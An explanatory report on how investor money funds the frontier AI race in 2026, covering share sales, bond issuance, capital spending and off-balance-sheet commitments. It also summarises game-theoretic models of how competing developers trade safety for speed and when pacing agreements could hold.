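# Investor capital, the AI race and the pricing of catastrophic risk

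## What is the AI race, and how is it paid for?

The AI race is the competition among a small number of companies to build the most capable artificial intelligence systems and lead the market for them. These companies, called frontier developers ("developers" for short), build AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google, whose DeepMind division makes Gemini. Other competitors include Meta, which owns Facebook; xAI, which Elon Musk founded and his rocket company SpaceX now owns; and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI.

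Some of the people who run these companies think their product could be extremely dangerous. In May 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Extinction is the most extreme form of what researchers call catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on the scale of a society or more. The companies kept building AI, and investors have since put hundreds of billions of dollars into the work. Does this money make it harder for the companies or governments to restrain the race? Do share and bond prices leave out the risk, so that developers raise capital more cheaply than they should?

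### What the companies compete for

Developers compete for customers, staff, computing power and the lead in capability. Success in one helps with the rest. A better model attracts customers, their payments attract investors, and the investors' money pays for the chips and researchers needed for the next model. Leads can change quickly. Dina reported in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (2026) that by August 2026 Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI on revenue while OpenAI's losses widened. Press reports in 2025 put some of Meta's job offers to individual researchers above $100 million.

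Computing power is the most expensive of the four. Training and running a large model takes many thousands of specialised chips, most of them graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia, in data centres that can use as much electricity as a city. Cloud companies own most of these data centres and rent out the computing power. The largest of these companies, known as hyperscalers, include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Google sells computing power to Anthropic, owns some of its shares and competes with it for customers.

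### Four terms

*Race dynamics* are the pressure on each developer to move faster, or spend less on safety, because rivals might get ahead. Similarly, a newspaper editor who would like another day to check a story might print it tonight because a rival paper could publish first. The strength of the pressure depends on how much winning is worth and how much harm a mistake would do, and researchers use formal models of racing to try to estimate it.

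*Productization* means turning AI models into products for sale and organising research around that business. The products have to work consistently and ship on schedule, and the research that still gets time and money is the work that might lead to the next one. For example, OpenAI released ChatGPT as a "research preview", and it became the company's main business.

An *externality* is a cost of someone's action that falls on others, so the person acting does not take it into account. For example, someone who burns garden waste saves a trip to the tip, but the smoke gets into the neighbours' washing. With AI, the worry is that a developer and its shareholders would profit from moving fast, while most of the people harmed by a catastrophe would own no part of the company.

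*Hazard* is the rate at which a catastrophe may occur per unit of time, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose a worn car tyre has a 1% chance of bursting in any month, provided it has lasted until then. The chance that it lasts n months is 0.99 to the power n, or about 89% for one year and 55% for five years. The chance that the tyre has burst keeps growing even though the monthly hazard stays the same. A tyre maker can estimate the hazard by testing many tyres. No such test record exists for AI catastrophes, so any figure for their hazard is a judgement or an assumption.

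### From donations to the stock market

The first frontier labs were funded by donations or by a parent company. Google bought DeepMind, then a small London research company, in 2014 and covered its losses for years. OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit with pledges of $1 billion from backers including Musk and Sam Altman, now its chief executive. OpenAI says donors gave it only about $130 million.

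That was far too little to pay for the computing OpenAI wanted. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. Microsoft also supplied the computing, so some of its investment came back as payment for cloud services. Cloud companies have financed AI developers in much the same way ever since.

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, showed that a very large number of people would use an AI chatbot, and investments in AI companies grew. In January 2023, Microsoft announced a further investment in OpenAI, which press reports put at $10 billion. Later that year, Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion and Google up to $2 billion in Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded in 2021.

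In 2026 the companies turned to the public markets. Google sold a rare 100-year bond in February, as Ma noted in *Fed staff are more worried about stock prices than tech debt* (2026). SpaceX, which includes xAI, raised $75 billion when it listed in June. In November Anthropic became the first major AI lab to list on the stock market, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

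Reports on AI funding often don't distinguish between money that investors have invested, money that companies have spent, and money that companies have only promised to pay. Adding these up would count some dollars several times. For example, when Google buys Anthropic shares, Anthropic can use the cash to rent computing from Google, and Google can spend the rent on a data centre.

### Money raised

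In May 2026 Anthropic sold $65 billion of new shares to private investors at a price that valued the company at $965 billion. Early reports of its November stock market listing, including CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), put the proceeds at a record $81.3 billion. The banks that ran the sale then used their option to buy another 147 million shares at $83 each, which brought the total to $93.5 billion by 20 November, when Anthropic (2026) announced that the sale had closed. About $91.6 billion went to the company, and the rest went to existing shareholders who sold.

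Alongside the listing, Anthropic sold $26.0 billion of shares at the same price in a private placement, a direct sale to chosen buyers. The buyers were Google, Microsoft and five companies that make chips or memory: AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Nvidia and an arm of TSMC. These shares carry no votes on ordinary matters, and the co-founders and an independent trust keep control of the board under the structure described in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The two sales together came to $119.5 billion. They valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, more than 50% above its value in May but below an earlier expectation of $2 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). Critics told McQue, in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), that the listing would test the company's commitment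 to put safety before commercial success.

OpenAI secured $122 billion in investor commitments in March 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Financial Times Reports OpenAI Seeks $20 Billion at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). It has since had more trouble raising money. In September it outlined a raise of $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, then cut this to no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion when too few investors came forward. At the start of November it had secured about $11 billion, according to *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026). A month later it was still struggling to close the round, and backers doubted the valuation, according to Kitson's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (2026). OpenAI may therefore raise less than its $20 billion target.

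OpenAI has also changed its plans for going public. In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that the company would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up. Altman then ruled out 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round*. By 1 December the company was aiming for the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

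Shares are only part of the money. The large cloud companies also borrow, mostly by selling bonds, and published totals differ because they cover different borrowers and dates:

- Companies such as Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon and Meta had sold almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August 2026, against $108 billion in all of 2025, as Robertson reported in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026).
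- Cloud companies and data-centre developers together had sold nearly $368 billion by late October, more than six times as much as a year earlier, according to 金融界's *AI融资热潮席卷全球债市* (2026), a Chinese report on the global bond market.
- The US central bank, the Federal Reserve, counts all debt tied to advanced computing, and had reached more than $680 billion by October, against $130 billion in all of 2023. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, set out its findings.

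The step from $220 billion to $680 billion is partly a change of definition, so these figures don't form a single trend. Even the widest total leaves out some private deals (EconoTimes, *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026*, 2026). AI has quickly taken a larger share of the market for company debt. According to the Fed's figures, advanced computing made up less than 6% of the bonds issued by non-financial companies with sound credit ratings in 2023, and about 31% in 2026. Investors and analysts think so much new debt has helped to push up real yields, which are bond returns after inflation.

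### Money spent

Most of the money goes into capital spending, which means data centres, chips and other equipment that lasts for years. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta expect to spend more than $720 billion on this in 2026, nearly three times what they spent two years ago, according to Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*. By the end of September the four had spent over $515 billion, more than $210 billion of it in the third quarter, according to the analyst Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. His total includes equipment that Amazon acquires through finance leases. Adding SpaceX brings the forecast for 2026 to as much as $828 billion, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*. Not all of this is for AI, and little of it is for any single model. Amazon, for instance, says only that its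 cloud business accounts for most of its spending.

The table gives the companies' forecasts as Fitzgerald and Quiroz-Gutierrez report them. Its last column shows free cash flow, the cash a business brings in minus its capital spending.

| Company | 2026 forecast, made in January | 2026 forecast, made in October | Free cash flow, third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | negative |
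| Alphabet (Google) | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | –$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion | positive |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | negative |
| SpaceX (with xAI) | not given | up to $88 billion | negative |

The last column shows why these companies are borrowing. Until recently they could pay for their data centres out of profits from advertising, software and cloud services. In the third quarter, Amazon's operations brought in $42.4 billion, but it spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment, a gap of about $35 billion (Moltzen, *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout’s Debt Challenge*, 2026). At that rate, Amazon spends more in two weeks than the $10 billion Microsoft reportedly put into OpenAI in 2023.

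Shareholders have begun to worry about this spending. On 30 October, after the companies reported their results, the firms in the Nasdaq 100 share index lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because of the spending and partly because of a poor forecast from the chip maker Intel. The companies still plan to spend more in 2027. Fitzgerald thinks the four cloud companies will probably spend a combined $1 trillion that year, unless there is some serious "pacing" of the market, which means deliberately developing AI more slowly than possible so that safety work can catch up.

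### Money promised

Beyond what they have borrowed and spent, the companies have signed contracts for years ahead. The Federal Reserve examined seven of them in November 2026 (Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle) and found more than $3 trillion of obligations that do not appear on their balance sheets as debt. Over $1 trillion of this is rent on leases that have not started. The remaining $2 trillion or more consists of guarantees and "take-or-pay" contracts, under which the customer pays whether or not it uses the service. Alphabet alone reported $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September.

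In a typical guarantee, a smaller AI company borrows against the GPUs it is buying, and the chip maker promises the lender that the chips will keep a certain value. Often the chip maker or a large cloud company is the borrower's supplier, guarantor and part-owner at once. According to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), the Fed calls this circular financing and thinks the large companies could lose much more in a downturn than the debts on their balance sheets suggest.

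The $3 trillion is an upper limit, and the Fed warns against comparing it directly with debt. The figure adds up payments due over many years without discounting the later ones, and a guarantee costs nothing if the chips hold their value. If demand for AI falls short, the losses will spread well beyond technology companies. High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold the riskier parts of the data-centre debt. The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion at stake in technology firms, data-centre developers, utilities and the funds that lend to them, according to Lichtenberg. The leases and take-or-pay contracts do not depend on how fast AI develops, so a company that chose to slow down would still owe the money.

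## Why would a developer move faster than it thinks is safe?

Even a developer with no leases or contracts to pay for would worry that its rivals would keep going if it slowed down. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh start from this exchange and ask why agreement is so hard.

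Researchers have studied this question with formal models. They describe each company with a few numbers and assume that it does whatever serves it best. They then look for a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no company can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Researchers can use these models to find which conditions make a race dangerous, but not to measure how dangerous the real race is, because nobody knows the true values of the numbers.

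### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model, still cited in later papers on the AI race, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so a less capable team can win by dropping its precautions. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

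Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". A team with an e of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an e of 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that there are n teams and none of them knows anyone's capability, even its own. They all choose the same safety level, so each has a 1/n chance of winning. Now one team considers cutting its safety by a small amount, ε. Its chance of winning goes up by about ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to a rival. The cut only does harm if the team would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/n, and in that case it adds ε to the chance of disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

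se/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en)

In the model, n is the number of teams, e is the enmity between them, and µ is how much skill matters relative to cutting corners. If µ is at least en, the teams take full precautions. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), which rises with more teams or more enmity and falls as skill matters more.

If µ = 2 and e = 1, two teams would take full precautions, but five teams would each choose a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster would be 60%. A team's precautions matter only if it wins, and each of the five has only a one-in-five chance of winning, yet it gains as much from cutting precautions as it would in a race between two.

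Armstrong and colleagues then gave the teams more information. With the same µ and e, their formulas produce these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble. When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader sets its safety level at the gap between itself and the runner-up, divided by e. This is just low enough that the runner-up won't try to overtake it. If e is 1 and the gap is 0.3, the safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%.

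Both results have exceptions. If µ and e are both 0.5, two teams that know only their own capabilities run a 78% risk, and telling them each other's capabilities reduces it to 67%. Adding teams can also reduce the risk when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks in this case and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

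### A catastrophe that everyone shares

One might expect developers to be more careful if a catastrophe would be worse. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this fails when the catastrophe would hit everyone equally. In Tan's model, two players race to deploy an AI that costs I and is worth V to the winner. It is safe with probability p. If it isn't safe, both players lose D. When the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

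- Leader: pV − (1 − p)D − I
- Follower: −(1 − p)D

The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same on both lines, so it doesn't affect which one a player prefers. The player prefers to lead whenever pV is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose I is 1, p is 0.5 and D is 10. A player would rather lead than follow if V is more than 2, but it expects a profit from leading only if V is more than 12. If V is 6, leading is worth −3 and following is worth −5, so the player deploys an AI even though it expects a loss. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", and a larger D makes it wider.

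A developer that believes it is more careful than its rival has even more reason to hurry. In the same example, if the rival's AI would be safe with probability 0.45 instead of 0.5, the developer wants to lead whenever V is greater than 1. Tan cites Amodei's argument that Anthropic must be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards.

Tan's result depends on the assumption that someone will deploy the AI anyway. If nobody else would deploy it, the player would compare −3 from leading with 0 from waiting, and wait. Tan discusses a model that Abraham, Kavner and Moon published at the research institute RAND in 2025, in which players choose whether to race before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the harm from a misaligned AI is greater than the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that the AI race is already under way, so a player has to assume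 its rival will speed up.

Tan also compares the two players at the moment of deployment, when the AI is equally dangerous whoever leads. In practice, developers choose how fast to work throughout the years before deployment, and those choices may change how dangerous the AI is.

### The price of a month's delay

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calculates how much a month's delay would have to reduce the danger for a developer to accept it. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capability research (work that makes its models more powerful). More capability research shortens the takeoff period, which leaves less time to learn about safety.

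Gan adds up the monthly hazard over the whole period to get the cumulative hazard, H. The probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where e is now the usual mathematical constant, about 2.718. For example, a cumulative hazard of 1.39 means a 75% probability. The "value of a month", V, is the amount by which one more month of delay would reduce H. The other symbols are:

- N is the number of developers.
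- r is the monthly discount rate, which measures how much value a developer's profits lose if they arrive a month later.
- κ (kappa) is the contest sensitivity, which measures how much speed helps a developer to win the prize, the extra profit that goes to the commercial leader. Each month of head start multiplies its odds against a rival by e^κ.
- π (pi) is the prize as a share of everything the developers have at stake. The rest is the common stake, which every developer keeps if no catastrophe happens, whoever leads. If the prize is Π and each developer's common stake is B, then π = Π/(Π + NB).

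Suppose all the developers are level, and one of them considers finishing a month sooner.

1. Its own work becomes more dangerous by V. Each developer accounts for 1/N of the industry's hazard, so the total goes up by V/N. A catastrophe at any developer would wipe out the profits of all of them.
2. Its profits arrive a month sooner, which is worth r.
3. Its chance of winning the prize goes up from 1/N by about κ(N − 1)/N². Compared with the total it expects to receive, Π/N + B, this is a gain of κ(N − 1)π/N.
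4. It stops speeding up when the cost equals the two gains, so V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying by N gives V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

A racing developer therefore accepts a month's delay only if the delay reduces cumulative hazard by at least Nr + κ(N − 1)π. Under a common rule that binds every developer to the same pace, skipping the delay would let them all finish a month sooner. The hazard would rise by the full V, nobody's odds of winning would change, and the only gain would be r. Developers would therefore accept the delay if it reduced cumulative hazard by at least r.

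Gan's baseline has three developers, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, a κ of 0.075 and a π of 0.5. With this κ, a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds by about 2.5. The hurdle for a racing developer has three parts:

- Discounting adds 0.25%.
- The externality adds 0.50%, because the developer counts only a third of the hazard that its speed creates.
- The contest for the prize adds 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5%.

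The total is 8.25% a month, 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. If the probability of catastrophe were 75%, a racing developer would accept a month's delay only if it cut that probability to about 73%. Under a common rule, a cut of less than a tenth of a percentage point would be enough.

The difference has a large effect on the length of the takeoff period:

| Who sets the pace | Computing used for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
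|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing developers | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, but speed doesn't help to win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Gan assumes that the developers' computing power doubles every six months, so it would grow almost 3,000-fold in 69 months. By the end, 0.06% of it would be more than all the computing power they had at the start, so a research share of 0.06% would not be a complete halt, although it looks like one.

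The common rule in this model sets the pace that would maximize the developers' combined earnings. Gan leaves out the harm that a catastrophe would do to everyone else and the benefits that customers would get from better AI. The best pace for society could therefore be slower or faster than the one the rule sets.

If only one developer slows down to the common-rule pace, its two rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35%, because they have one fewer serious competitor and a better chance of winning a prize that a catastrophe would destroy. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, only 27% of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. A voluntary promise by all three wouldn't last, because each would gain by speeding up again.

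Gan finds that complete open source, in which every developer publishes its capability findings immediately, would work as well as a common rule. No developer could get ahead, so there would be no contest. Extra research by one developer would bring everyone's finish forward and increase the hazard for the whole industry. For each month saved, the developer would weigh the whole of V against r, as under a common rule. Real companies would probably fall short of this, and any delay in publishing or research kept private would give the discoverer a head start. Foreign rivals could also use the published findings, a possibility that Gan's model doesn't cover.

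Requiring more safety research would help much less without a limit on developers' speed. If every developer had to spend 25% of its computing on safety instead of 5%, racing developers would put all the rest into capability research and none into serving customers. The probability of catastrophe would fall to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also limited their speed. Gan therefore doesn't expect the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 that provides for safety audits but sets no speed limit, to slow the race.

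### Where Gan's numbers come from

The 75% is an assumption from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in August 2026. The group says it is highly uncertain, and gives the 75%, the 18 months and the three companies "for the sake of example".

Gan also tries a 25% probability of catastrophe. A racing developer then accepts a month's delay if it cuts cumulative hazard by 1.7%, and a common rule reduces the probability of catastrophe to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. At probabilities below about 12%, the calibration stops working, because discounting and the externality alone would make developers go faster than Gan assumes they do. Surveys of AI researchers have found typical estimates of 5% to 10%, although these aren't estimates for a full-speed takeoff, which would probably be more dangerous.

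Gan didn't measure contest sensitivity either. Gan assumes that racing developers spend half of their computing on capability research, and finds the κ that would lead them to do so. At that pace the value of a month is 8.25%. Discounting and the externality account for only 0.75%, so the contest has to account for the other 7.5%. This shows how strong the competition would have to be for developers facing a 75% risk to go that fast, but it doesn't show that the prize drives the real race. The calculation also fixes only the product of κ and π, so a larger prize that depended less on speed would fit equally well.

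How much of the danger comes from the contest depends on the order of the calculation. If Gan removes the contest first, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and a common rule. If Gan first makes each developer count all the hazard that its own research creates, the hurdle falls to 0.25% + 2.5% = 2.75%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 33%. Removing the contest after that closes the remaining 39% of the gap.

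The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A developer that ignores two-thirds of the hazard it creates will take three times as much risk for the same prize. Averaged over the two orders, competition for the prize accounts for 65% of the danger, or 44% if the full-speed probability of catastrophe is 25%, so it would be wrong to attribute nine-tenths of the danger to it.

In the model, delay is useful only if developers learn about safety during it. Gan assumes that a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage by about 64%. If this research taught them nothing, going slower would only expose the world to dangerous AI for longer, and even a common rule wouldn't slow development. If takeoff lasted less than about 13 months, no value of κ would lead developers to choose the research share that Gan assumes.

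A common rule carries much less risk than racing in every case where Gan reports both figures. That comparison is more reliable than the exact probabilities or the share of the risk that comes from racing.

### More rivals

More developers usually make the race more dangerous in these models, but for different reasons. In Gan's model, each extra developer is another rival to take the prize from, and each developer takes into account a smaller share of the hazard. With the prize fixed at three times a developer's common stake, the hurdle is 5.0% a month for two developers, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four, and the probability of catastrophe is 53%, 75% and 81%, respectively. Gan assumes here that the number of developers doesn't affect the industry's hazard at a given pace. If each new developer adds its own hazard instead, developers may slow down as the industry grows, but the total risk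 still increases in every case Gan tried, up to five developers.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies an industry with a fixed amount of resources. Each company divides its resources between speed and safety in developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. When the same resources are split among more companies, the industry puts more of them into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

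They also find that above a critical number of companies, companies race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. With fewer competitors, they can expect to profit from reaching it. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that the racing companies would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not they took part, so they "may as well participate" and hope to win, which is also how Tan's players reason.

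Giving every company more resources always brings AGI forward, but if there are fewer companies than this critical number, they may also use the extra resources to make it safer. Restricting computing power could therefore backfire in an industry with few companies. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and giving more support to those that remain.

According to UChicago Harris, the model also implies that rivals would slow down if one company could convincingly commit to doing so. In Gan's baseline, however, a small slowdown by one developer has no effect on the others. They would slow down too if the prize were larger relative to the common stake, and speed up if it were smaller. A company that slows down to set an example is relying on conditions that nobody has measured.

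### When companies slow down without a government

In Gan's model, each developer chooses one research share for the whole takeoff period, so it can't respond if a rival changes pace. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two companies change speed at any time, and study when companies that care only about profit would pace themselves without government help.

Each company can develop at any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research raises the level of capability that people can handle safely. This safety threshold rises at a constant speed g, which is below full speed. There is no danger as long as both companies stay at or below the threshold. If either goes above it, both face a hazard that may grow with how far above it that company is. A catastrophe would permanently end both companies' profits.

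A company's profits grow at rate α as its own capability advances at full speed, and shrink at rate β as its rival's does. If both race, their profits grow at α − β. If both pace themselves along the safety threshold, profits grow more slowly, at g(α − β), but there is no risk. Racing therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to profit growth, and in return the companies accept the hazard. Because the hazard can change as they race, Fudenberg and Koh convert it into an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make racing worth the same. Joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing when:

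effective hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

Suppose safety advances at half the companies' top speed, so g is 0.5, and racing together would increase profits by 4% a year. The threshold is 0.5 × 0.04, or 2% a year. With a discount rate of 10%, pacing is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.02), or 12.5 times current annual profits. Racing with an effective hazard of 3% is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.04 + 0.03), or about 11.1 times. If the hazard were 1%, racing would be worth 14.3 times current profits, so the companies would prefer it.

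Above the threshold, both companies would be better off if both slowed down, but they may still race. A company that is ahead and slows down alone gives up (1 − g)α of profit growth, because its capability grows more slowly while its rival's keeps advancing. If α is 10% and β is 6%, which fits the 4% above, slowing down alone costs 5% a year. When the effective hazard is between 2% and 5%, pacing and racing are both equilibria, and each company will pace if it expects the other to and race if it doesn't. Above 5%, a company that is ahead gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does, so racing whatever happens is no longer an equilibrium.

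A high hazard favours pacing here because each company knows that its rival also wants to survive. When one slows down, the other has a reason to slow down too. Tan's players don't expect slowing down to help, because they assume that someone will deploy the AI whatever they do. The disagreement about whether fear of a catastrophe would restrain the race is therefore largely about how rivals would respond.

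Faster safety research also favours pacing, since the companies give up less growth by staying within the safety threshold. Patience does too, if the hazard gets worse the longer they race. But if their models are already far beyond the threshold, the companies may prefer to keep racing, because safety research would take a long time to catch up and they would lose growth and remain in danger while they waited.

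These companies consider only their own profits. If they also considered the harm to everyone else, they would slow down at lower levels of risk.

### What rivals can see

A company can respond to a rival's speed only if it knows how fast the rival is moving. Developers often use new models internally before releasing them, so outsiders may not know how advanced those models are. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay of length L before a company can see its rival's progress. A company that secretly returns to full speed can build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival notices. The rival can then speed up too, but the first company keeps its lead and the extra profits it brings.

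When the hazard is in the middle range, pacing only works if the delay is short enough. In the example above, with a constant hazard of 3% a year, companies could keep pacing with a delay of up to about 4.8 years. At 2.5% the limit would be about 2.2 years, and at 2% they could tolerate no delay. These limits are long because the growth rates in the example are low. If profits, discounting and hazard all moved ten times as fast, the limit at a hazard of 30% a year would be less than six months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR, which tests AI models, could work inside the companies and report on unreleased models, so that rivals would find out sooner.

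This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that more information usually makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose a safety level once and can't react to each other afterwards. Learning about a rival can tell those teams that the race is close, but it can't help them keep an agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can use information to check that a rival is still going slowly, and respond if it isn't.

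A later paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, shows that the danger from information is limited even without agreements. Competitors who learn they are close may cut their precautions, but those who learn they are far apart may feel less pressure to do so. Disclosing competitors' capabilities is more dangerous than keeping them private only if a small lead almost guarantees victory; otherwise, disclosure is better overall. An outside evaluator might provide the benefit of disclosure at less risk by reporting whether each company has kept to the agreed pace, without revealing who is ahead.

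*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, considers two companies that can stop developing but can't start again. If each could see immediately when the other stopped, and the danger eventually outweighed the gains, both would stop by a definite point. If news travelled slowly, they might race forever, because a company that stopped would fall behind and remain in danger until its rival found out. Faster reporting can still have drawbacks.

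In the next version of the model, each company is also unsure whether its rival is rational or would never stop. If trust is low, both race until a catastrophe happens. If trust is high, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever. At levels of trust in between, they might stop at once or never stop, and somewhat faster reporting can make things worse. Each company then loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, so neither wants to stop first. Stopping early becomes an equilibrium again only if reporting is fast enough for the rival to follow almost immediately.

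## How does more investment change the race?

Investors can change most of the numbers in these models. Their money can raise the value of winning, fund another rival or buy more chips. Amodei (2026) warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. But a company with plenty of money can also afford to wait.

### The prize and the common stake

Investors could value Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion because they expect several developers to make large profits, whoever leads, or because they expect the leader to take nearly everything and think Anthropic has a good chance of leading. In Gan's model, profits that go to every developer slow the race, while profits that go only to the leader speed it up.

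The baseline has three developers and a prize three times as large as each developer's common stake, so π, the prize's share of everything at stake, is 3/(3 + 3), or 0.5. The table shows how the hurdle for a month's delay, Nr + κ(N − 1)π, changes if only the prize or only the common stake doubles. Gan reports the baseline result, and the other figures are new calculations from the formula.

| Change | π | Hurdle for a month's delay |
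|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1/2 | 8.25% |
| The prize doubles | 2/3 | 10.75% |
| Every common stake doubles | 1/3 | 5.75% |
| Both double | 1/2 | 8.25% |

If both double, the hurdle doesn't change, because each developer has twice as much to gain from speed and twice as much to lose in a catastrophe. So an investment boom that makes the whole industry more valuable doesn't necessarily speed up the race.

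Gan reports results for two other values of π. Tripling the prize would raise π to 0.75. Developers then put 95% of their computing into capability research, the most the model allows, and the probability of catastrophe rises from 75% to 81%. Tripling the common stake instead would lower π to 0.25. Developers then put 8% of their computing into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%.

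Nobody has measured π for the real industry. Anthropic's stock market filing suggests the company thinks the prize is large. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve recursive self-improvement, which means using AI to build more capable AI. On the other hand, Google owns part of Anthropic, so it would keep some of the profits if Anthropic won.

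### More rivals

Money from Amazon and Google helped Anthropic become a serious rival to OpenAI. In Gan's model, each extra developer raises the hurdle, and the pace rises with it. Two developers put 11% of their computing into capability research and take almost 28 months to get through the takeoff period. Three put in 50% and take 18 months, and four put in 95% and take less than 15.

If each new developer also adds its own hazard, Gan's alternative formula gives a hurdle of about 7.5% for two developers, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. The hurdle falls beyond three because each developer's chance of winning is so small that the prize matters less relative to its own common stake.

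Investment could also reduce competition if most of it went to one company. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models companies that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance improves a company's chance of winning, while a disaster hurts everyone. In the model, if a subsidy makes computing power cheap enough for one company, its rivals can hardly compete, so it no longer needs to prioritize performance and can spend heavily on safety. The probability of a disaster approaches zero as the subsidy grows.

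A small subsidy can make a disaster more likely, because the company is still in a close race and may use its cheaper computing to build a more powerful system without making it correspondingly safer. Some investors might back a developer because they think it is more careful than its rivals. Jensen and colleagues find that subsidizing such a company usually lowers the risk of disaster if it is much more careful, but often raises the risk if it is only somewhat more careful. By "careful" they mean that the company believes safety is expensive to achieve. Other definitions gave less reliable results, and companies in the model can't enter or leave the race.

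So far investors have not settled on one winner. Anthropic has raised far more than OpenAI this autumn, but OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX are still spending enough to compete.

### More computing power

Developers can spend new money on chips, and more chips make research faster. Gan assumes that a developer needs four times as much computing to do capability research twice as fast. If it had half as much computing for research, the 18-month takeoff period would last about 22 months. With twice as much, the same formula gives about 14.4 months.

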